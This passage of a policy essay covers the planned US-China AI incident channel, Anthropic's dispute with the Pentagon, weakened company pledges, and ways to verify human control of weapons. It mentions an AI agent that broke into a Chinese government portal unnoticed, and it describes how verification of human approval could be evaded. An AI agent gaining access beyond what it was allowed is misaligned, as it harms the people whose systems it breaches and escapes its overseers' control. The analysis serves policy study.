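An agreement between countries to warn each other could help with incidents that the victim cannot detect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel at their summit in Washington a few days later.

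The two governments describe the agreement differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents," according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents," according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House says the leaders agreed to use its term.

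This may only be a difference in terminology, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if American officials applied the term only to the most advanced models, Chinese officials could count an accident with a cheap autonomous drone as an incident when the Americans would not.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September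 agreement did not mention testing or human control.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would call for a warning under Triolo's description but probably not under Chan's.

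A high threshold would keep trivial reports out of the channel, but it would also miss break-ins that do little damage and look like preparation for something worse. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

It is also unclear who would staff a channel for AI incidents and what each government should do after an alert. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of policy recommendations, argues that existing hotlines lack the speed, technical expertise and protocols that such incidents require. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

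Even through a well-run channel, governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of. Triolo said that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese portal on 18 June, the American government could not have warned Beijing that day, because OpenAI had not noticed. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a day of discovery would have brought the warning forward from September to August, but a warning in June would have required better monitoring by OpenAI.

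The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said on 20 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails," but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details beyond that. Bessent described a separate understanding about human involvement in major military decisions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November, or whether either government can yet send an alert through the channel.

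## Why is it hard for one country to hold back alone?

A government may have good reasons to keep people in charge of a decision that its rivals have handed to AI. It then has to stick to that choice for years, while suppliers offer to automate the decision and voters ask why their country isn't using AI as its rivals do.

The best-documented recent attempt to hold back came from a company. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government punished it.

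### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

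In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk," or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

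Two days later, Amodei publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected that current AI models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and said he had offered to help the Pentagon improve the models. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense." He also pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other implied it was essential.

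On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company." Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal letter that followed was narrower and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

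Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a memo of 2 March, arguing that a hostile supplier could disable a model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. By his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits, and an army could hardly fight on those terms. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

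The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in a related case, objects to any "private veto over lawful operations." It thinks officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, not companies. This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it does not show that the technology works. Manufacturers routinely warn customers about what a product cannot safely do. Anthropic went further and forbade the use, which is harder to defend when the customer is an elected government.

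### A split in the courts

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them. As evidence, she cited an email in which Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal, two days after Michael had described the company as an unacceptable threat. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

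The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that in April the court refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions." But the judges said that a company's motives do not matter under this law, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

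According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority reached this view even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

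On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

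That day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations.

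### When someone else will do it

Whichever side wins in court, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day the government blacklisted Anthropic, and that xAI began supplying its Grok model too. OpenAI's head of national security said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. But a model in the cloud can still recommend targets, and the officer checking them may have only twenty seconds for each one.

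One company can rarely hold back a government that has several suppliers. Suppose four companies could each do a job, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing on principle. The chance that at least one accepts is 59%. A company may also see little reason to give up the contract if it expects the military to get the technology anyway.

A supplier has some leverage because replacing it takes time. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used Claude in Iran hours after the blacklisting, because it was built into the military's Maven targeting software. The government allowed six months to remove it.

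Anthropic survived the punishment and listed its shares in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but Lin's injunction had blocked much of the punishment. Anthropic told her court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Another company with doubts about a military contract might now decide not to voice them.

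Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher whom Hiebert quotes, warns that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line starts a "race to the bottom" that could spread to rival countries. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. Chinese officials could read the dispute as a sign that Washington wants autonomous weapons soon, but they could have concluded that from Hegseth's January memo.

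Countries can also replace each other as suppliers. The United States long refused to sell armed drones to most countries that wanted them, and Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese ones. In 2020 the first Trump administration loosened the American rules. An exporter that refuses to sell a more autonomous weapon could likewise lose buyers to another country.

### Promises that depend on competitors

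Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which at the time analysed drone footage. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025), which explained the new principles, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead it. Five months later, Google was among the companies that won Pentagon AI contracts, though dropping the pledge does not in itself mean that Google is building weapons.

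Anthropic weakened a different promise in the same week that it defied Hegseth. Its earlier policy committed it to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

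A company has a sensible reason to promise to pause only if it has a significant lead. If a careful company stops while others continue, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. But if every company adopts the same condition, nobody pauses in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. The promise applies only when one company is far ahead, which is when stopping is easiest.

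A promise to pause if competitors also pause would work differently. Two evenly matched companies could both keep it, as in an assurance game, if each could tell what the other was doing. Governments can choose between the same two kinds of promise. Promising to keep officers in charge while ahead gives a rival no reason to hold back, but promising to keep them in charge as long as the rival does the same might give it one.

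The Google and Anthropic cases show that even companies that took public positions on safety found it hard to keep promises that could put them behind. They are weaker evidence about states. A company can quickly rewrite its principles, while a government may need to change a law. Companies can also go bankrupt or, as Anthropic did, fall out with their own government, and large countries rarely face such immediate threats. But a state that falls behind may risk invasion, which a company does not. The cases therefore suggest how competition weakens a promise, but not how fast this would happen to a state.

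### Voters, and a president who won't slow down

Voters may be less likely to reward leaders for keeping machines out of decisions to kill when other countries are developing autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans. Participants became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use such weapons to protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that earlier polls had overstated public opposition by asking about the weapons without context.

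A later Brookings Institution poll of 2,000 American internet users found a similar pattern (Darrell West, *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare*, 2018). In it, 30% wanted the government to develop AI for warfare and 39% did not, but if adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. The poll was not a strict replication, because it asked about AI in warfare generally. Both studies predate the war in Ukraine and today's language models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

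If opinion still works this way, a government that holds back has a problem it can't solve at home. Its policy may be popular until a rival deploys the weapon, and then lose support just when the government needs it most. The same may happen if voters only believe the rival has deployed it, even if they are wrong.

The same concern about rivals appears in the broader debate about slowing AI. In September 2026 Amodei and other technology executives called for slower AI development. Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He accepted some precautions, however, signing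 a voluntary accord with six technology companies the same day.

If the United States slowed its AI development, it would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, and China might not slow down in return. Some supporters of restraint accept part of this argument. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls for governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI, but says that a state that slows its own development alone "risks falling behind rivals." It concludes that lasting restraint requires countries to verify what the others are doing. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) disputes the image of a race with a finish line, but agrees that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other.

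This is mainly a reason to keep building AI, and a weaker reason for a government to let AI make decisions. The EU delayed its AI Act partly to stay competitive, which suggests that politicians don't always distinguish between the two.

### Giving up germs

The United States once gave up a class of weapons without waiting for its rival. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker attributes the decision partly to doubts about their military value. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and a change in the wind could carry them back to the army that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

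The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

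Some Soviet officials apparently never believed that the Americans had stopped. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the United States may have added to their doubts. The FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information, including claims that an American programme was continuing in secret. If he was right, one part of the government undermined the example that another was trying to set.

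The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme even after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet one. It did not need to match the Soviet programme, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack and its scientists could work on vaccines.

Kritski and Almeida cite the convention as an example of fear leading to restraint. Fear probably helped, but Soviet leaders had as much reason to fear an epidemic as American leaders did, and they built the weapons anyway. The low military value of germs and the existence of an alternative seem to explain the American decision better.

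### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Several nuclear powers have said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use these weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and China joined the United States in a short, similar statement in 2024.

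Countries that make these promises give up little, as the United States did when it renounced germ weapons. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch a few seconds sooner, and it could lose a great deal from a false alarm. The United States could keep its promise even if it thought Russia would break a similar one, because an automated Russian launch system would not make an American one more useful.

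The promises are also vague. They leave room for AI to analyse warnings and suggest responses, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on. Nobody outside these governments can check whether the promises are being kept.

North Korea, by contrast, has a small arsenal and a leader whom enemies might try to kill first, so it has more to gain from a nuclear response that does not depend on him. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this may mean that officers have standing orders, with no machine involved.

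### Does restraint pay for itself?

Amodei's refusal rested partly on the claim that unreliable weapons harm the side that uses them. If so, a country is safer holding back whatever its rivals do, and it doesn't need a treaty or anyone's trust to do so. In the small model of air defences, this would mean the average loss from accidents was greater than the advantage of delegating.

How much a country loses by holding back depends heavily on what it would use instead of AI. Suppose an army sends 100 drones against enemy vehicles while the enemy jams their radio links. (The numbers are invented.) If pilots fly the drones, 20 hit enemy vehicles. If software chooses the targets, 70 do, but another 2 hit the army's own vehicles. Using software adds 50 enemy vehicles hit and 2 of the army's own, so the army should hold back only if losing one of its own vehicles is worse than missing 25 of the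 enemy's.

Now suppose that the jamming stops and pilots can hit 65. The software still causes 2 losses but adds only 5 hits, so the army needs it less and should hold back if losing one of its own vehicles is worse than missing 2.5 of the enemy's.

A military may keep an automated system even after it kills people on its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The United States kept the Patriot because people are too slow to stop many missiles without such a system.

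The harm from an unreliable system also often falls on people other than its users. A targeting system that mistakes civilians for soldiers may do little damage to the army using it, at least in the short run. Unreliability also becomes a weaker reason to hold back as the technology improves. Amodei's objection in February 2026 was to what AI models could do at the time, and a company or government that refuses only because a system is unreliable will have no reason to refuse once it works.

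Officials can also agree about the danger without agreeing to hold back. Michael's memo described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation," but he used this to justify dropping a supplier rather than to argue for keeping the models away from weapons. Hegseth had already told commanders that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

So the benefits of restraint sometimes make up for its disadvantages, but mostly where a country has another way to do the job. A government can develop such alternatives by itself. For example, the fibre-optic cables on Ukrainian and Russian drones let pilots keep control despite jamming. Funding alternatives like these reduces the disadvantage of leaving decisions to people, even if no rival promises to do the same.

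## How could a country prove that people still decide?

A country that keeps people in charge of its weapons benefits more if its rivals know it does. In an assurance game, where each country prefers to keep people in charge as long as the others do, this knowledge gives rivals a reason to do the same. But rivals can see very little of how another country makes its decisions.

### Why human control is hard to see

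Many arms limits have covered weapons that other countries could count. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for verification, perhaps because governments assumed they could see each other building battleships. The United States and the Soviet Union later used satellites to check limits on missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, but only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War that do.

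When two weapons look alike, inspectors can sometimes measure a physical difference. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

There may be no physical difference between a drone that picks its own targets and one that a pilot controls. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that the same attack drone may alternate between the two modes from mission to mission. An army could also convert thousands of drones overnight with an update, whereas building thousands of missiles would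 take years.

Training a powerful AI model is easier to check than running one, because training takes large data centres. A leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but it can then run on just a few, and a small drone needs even less computing power. Even for training, Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

Seeing a person at the controls doesn't prove that the person is making the decision. An officer who approves a strike after twenty seconds presses the same button as one who has studied the target for an hour. Similarly, if a bank makes an employee sign every refused loan, the signature doesn't show how carefully the employee considered the application. Gubrud and Altmann ask whether an operator must move a cursor over a target to "select" it, or whether it is enough to say "Go" when the software offers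 only one.

Countries also have good reasons to keep inspectors out. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which checks on compliance can also reveal weaknesses. For example, an inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks also learns how to disguise tanks from it. An honest country may therefore refuse an inspection, as a cheat would, so its rivals can't conclude much from a refusal.

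### How much checking is enough?

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose two countries agree to keep people in charge of their air defences, and the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma apply every year. Each country gets 0 a year while both keep the agreement. If one secretly delegates, it gets 1 a year and the honest country gets −5. Once the honest country finds out, both delegate permanently and get −4 a year.

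The more a government cares about the future, the more it fears this punishment. Its discount factor, δ, measures how much next year counts compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year feels like a loss of 9 now. A loss of 4 every year from next year onwards feels like a loss of 4δ/(1 − δ) now, which is 36 if δ is 0.9 and 4 if δ is 0.5.

A year of cheating brings a gain of 1 and a chance *p* of this punishment. Cheating doesn't pay if *p* × 4δ/(1 − δ) is more than 1, or in other words if

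*p* > (1 − δ)/(4δ).

The chance of detection therefore has to be more than about 3% a year if δ is 0.9, and more than 25% if δ is 0.5.

A 3% chance of detection each year seems achievable even for inspectors with poor access, but it may leave the honest country badly exposed. Suppose the other country's new leader expects a war and cares much less about the future, so that δ falls to 0.5. That leader will cheat. At that rate of detection, inspectors will take 33 years on average to notice, and there is a 74% chance that they will find nothing in the first ten. The honest country loses 5 every year until they detect the cheating.

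*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a stricter test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary. Inspectors must detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. To have a 90% chance of discovering the cheating within three years, inspectors in the example would need a 54% chance of finding it each year, about eighteen times the chance needed to deter a patient government.

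The calculation also relies on an optimistic assumption about the punishment. If both governments expected to restore the agreement after two years, the punishment would be much weaker, and even a patient government would cheat unless the chance of detection were above 15%. False alarms could also end the agreement. If inspectors had a 2% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest country, and any false accusation caused the agreement to collapse, the chance of collapse within twenty years would be about one in three even if nobody cheated.

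### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann think it is virtually impossible to prove in advance that a weapon can't attack by itself. They propose checking afterwards whether a person authorised each attack. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) gives a more recent version of the plan.

Whenever someone fires a remotely operated weapon, the control station would record what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander. The country would keep this record, and a computer would turn it into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record even slightly. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function reduces the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters.

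A tamper-resistant "glass box," whose design everyone knows, would store the hash with the time of the command and send the hash to a second box on the weapon. The second box would separately record when the weapon fired. If the command came first and the weapon received the hash, the two boxes were in contact at the time of the attack.

An international organisation would regularly collect the hashes, from which a spy could learn nothing useful. Months later, once the details no longer affected the fighting, it could ask for some of the full records and check that they matched the hashes. It might choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

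Random checks could be quite effective. Suppose a country carries out 1,000 drone attacks in a year, 20 of them without human approval, and inspectors examine 50 records chosen at random. They have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If they can recognise a violation, their chance of detecting one is far above the 3% or 25% needed for deterrence, and would also satisfy the stricter test.

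Violations are hard to recognise. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the computer sealed it, but not that the record was true in the first place. A country might stage the video or have software send the operator's commands. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and hope to make the evidence difficult to forge.

A country could also use weapons without a glass box. If the victim reported such an attack, inspectors could ask for the matching record, but they would first need to know whose weapon it was.

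The recorded times and commands would at least offer some evidence of hasty approvals, such as an officer approving 200 targets in an hour and rejecting none. An army could respond by making officers wait two minutes before each approval, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from delegating.

Records are also hard to keep for Ukraine's drones, because many of them destroy themselves when they attack and jamming often cuts the link just before impact. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests that the control station store the information sent before the attack, but he says the rules still need work. These records could show that a pilot had marked a target, but not what the software did after the link failed.

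In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that these records, together with inspections and intelligence, would be enough to deter cheating. They expected militarily powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing that would be hard to hide. That expectation about testing is still plausible for a large warship, but less so for cheap drones, which an army can test in combat and update within days.

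Altmann thinks the technology is affordable and the main problem is political will. Even if governments agreed to the plan, it would do little to calm a crisis, because the proof would arrive months too late.

### Limits on numbers, range and location

Countries could instead limit weapons based on features they can see. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of swarms of small armed drones. A ban on only the autonomous ones would be difficult to check, but a ban on all small armed drones would not require anyone to examine software. Cold War treaties used the same approach when they banned certain missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

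Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, which inspectors could check by looking for bomb bays or guns. But countries would then also have to give up drones that people control. He thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already have armed drones. Ukraine, which relies on them heavily, would have particular reason to refuse.

Limits on where countries keep their drones might be more acceptable. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to reach a border 2 kilometres away, but half an hour if its base is 50 kilometres back. A neighbour still wouldn't know whether a person controlled the drone, but it would have time to let its own officers decide how to respond. The limit would make it less tempting to delegate that decision to AI, and no country would have to prove that people controlled its drones.

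Keeping weapons away from a border works best for large drones, ships and missile launchers, which satellites can find. A country planning an attack might secretly move small drones to the border anyway, since one truck can carry dozens. Limits on the number of weapons have a similar weakness, because a factory that makes drones for farmers could switch to military ones.

### Inspecting the software

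Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect software without exposing all of it. A drone has many subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release. Inspectors would examine only the subsystems involved in using force, and assume that AI might control everything else.

Inspectors would then trace where the command to fire can come from. The drone fails if the command can come from a part they are not allowed to examine. It passes if a checkpoint in the software accepts a firing command only from a human operator. The checkpoint could still let through target coordinates from a navigation system.

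Many existing weapons would need to be redesigned before they could pass such an inspection, because their subsystems are too closely connected. A drone that passed might still depend on AI to choose its targets. If software supplies the coordinates and an officer approves them without thinking, the army has delegated the decision even though the checkpoint worked as intended.

Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips. Mittelsteadt considers this a useful first check for large systems, but a small drone may not need these chips, since ordinary processors can run AI too.

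The country could change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code, and perhaps install a device that regularly reports the current hash. But every update changes the hash, so an honest army that updates its drones weekly would trigger a warning every week, and inspectors would have to approve each version or learn to ignore the warnings. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that inspections will remain a weak solution until someone solves the problem of quick updates. The programs that cooperate by reading each other's code face the same problem.

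The June 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that arms control is unprepared for military AI, because nobody can reliably verify that an advanced model won't make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers are trying to work out how such models reach their decisions, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince experts in every country. The paper calls on AI researchers to take a leading role in developing better methods.

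It also proposes studying whether limits on the computing power used for military AI would reduce the risks. Such limits might restrain the most powerful systems but would do little about delegation to simple ones. If they covered only military systems, a country might train a model in a civilian data centre and give it to the army later.

Part of this pessimism applies less to human control, because inspectors don't need to predict what a model will do to check whether a person approved an attack. But they do need to understand the model to judge whether its advice left that person a real choice.

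The political concerns the paper raises are harder to answer. The paper compares military AI with biology, where many governments and companies do research with both peaceful and military uses, and where decades of talks have failed to produce a formal system of inspections. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. If two countries with long experience of counting warheads can't keep such a treaty in force, they may struggle to agree on inspecting software.

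### Signals of intent

A country that can't prove what its machines do might still convince rivals that it intends to keep its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a more extreme version of this problem, in which the United States tries to reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival if advanced AI gave it overwhelming power.

They find that a country can't show it is peaceful just by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive country would make it too. The same problem applies to delegation. In the air-defence example, an honest country that wins its rival's trust gets 0 a year instead of −4, while a cheat gets 1 instead of −4. The cheat gains more from being trusted, so if scrapping some drones in public were enough to win that trust, it would scrap them as readily as the honest country would.

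A better signal costs a country less if it keeps its promise than if it breaks it. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could leave money or other assets with a third party, who would keep them if it broke its promise. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching a cheat each year, a deposit worth more than ten times the gain from a year of cheating would make the expected loss exceed that gain, even without any other punishment. The deposit would make modest inspections more effective, but it would be useless if there were no chance of detection.

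Training thousands of drone pilots might send a similar signal, since the expense makes more sense if people will fly the drones. Rivals could see the schools and perhaps the recruitment advertisements. But an army could keep the pilots in reserve and let software do most of the flying, so the training would be weak evidence by itself.

Leaders may look bad if they break a public promise, which gives them a reason to keep it. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A new president may also have different intentions. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could use Directive 3000.09 to signal restraint, but warn that rivals might take any revision as a sign that the Pentagon had discovered something new about AI.

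Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. It becomes more feasible if rivals are uncertain about American capabilities and intentions, and several imperfect measures together may be enough to prevent an attack. Reassuring rivals about delegation should be easier, because a country gains far less from secretly automating its air defences than from being able to dominate the world, but delegation is also easier to hide.

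### What made past limits last

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons from medieval crossbows to cluster bombs. They found that limits are more likely to succeed if the weapon seems horrible and isn't very useful. It also helps if the rule is clear, armies can follow it in battle, countries can see whether others obey it, and only a few countries have to agree.

Whether a weapons ban holds depends mostly on how useful the weapon is. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were effective, and armies were using them widely by the end of the twelfth century. The modern ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held much better. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables could similarly give armies an alternative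 to autonomous drones, making a limit on autonomous ones easier to accept.

Simple bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Governments tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, but abandoned the restrictions in wartime. Requiring a person to approve every attack is less simple than it sounds. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against missiles that arrive too quickly for a person to respond, and an army that keeps losing drones to jamming would be tempted to widen the exemption.

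Careless wording in a treaty can also leave gaps. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. If a treaty banned only weapons that attack without any human action, an army could comply by having an officer approve a hundred targets with one click. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that rules for new technology focus on a weapon's purpose, since the technical details will change.

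Complicated rules worked for years between the United States and the Soviet Union, but only two countries had to agree, and the rules covered what they built and deployed in peacetime.

Fear of retaliation has often done more than the law to keep countries within limits. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could respond in kind. Such deterrence may be especially hard to reproduce for limits on delegating decisions to AI. Soldiers usually know when the enemy has used gas, but the survivors of a drone attack may not know whether a person chose them as targets, so their government may not know there is a violation to retaliate for.

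Restraint of this kind can also end by accident. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared Britain would do the same to Germany. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could end an agreement in much the same way.

By these standards, a rule against automated nuclear launches has the best prospects, even though outsiders couldn't check it. The rule is easy to state, few countries have nuclear weapons, and most of them have little reason to cheat.

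Large armed drones and ships near a disputed border are a harder case, though rivals can see where they are. AI that recommends targets is the hardest case because it is useful to any army that collects more images than its analysts can review, dozens of countries could build or buy it, and nobody has agreed on when advice becomes a decision.

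## What have states agreed, and has it changed their incentives?

By early December 2026, governments had agreed on several texts about military AI, but no treaty specifically required an army to leave any decision to a person. The texts are recommendations, voluntary declarations, and statements made after summits. They can still change a government's incentives if it would face serious consequences for breaking them, or if they give it good reason to think that its rivals will hold back too.

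### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2013 they asked for an informal meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). After three such meetings, they set up a formal expert group in 2016.

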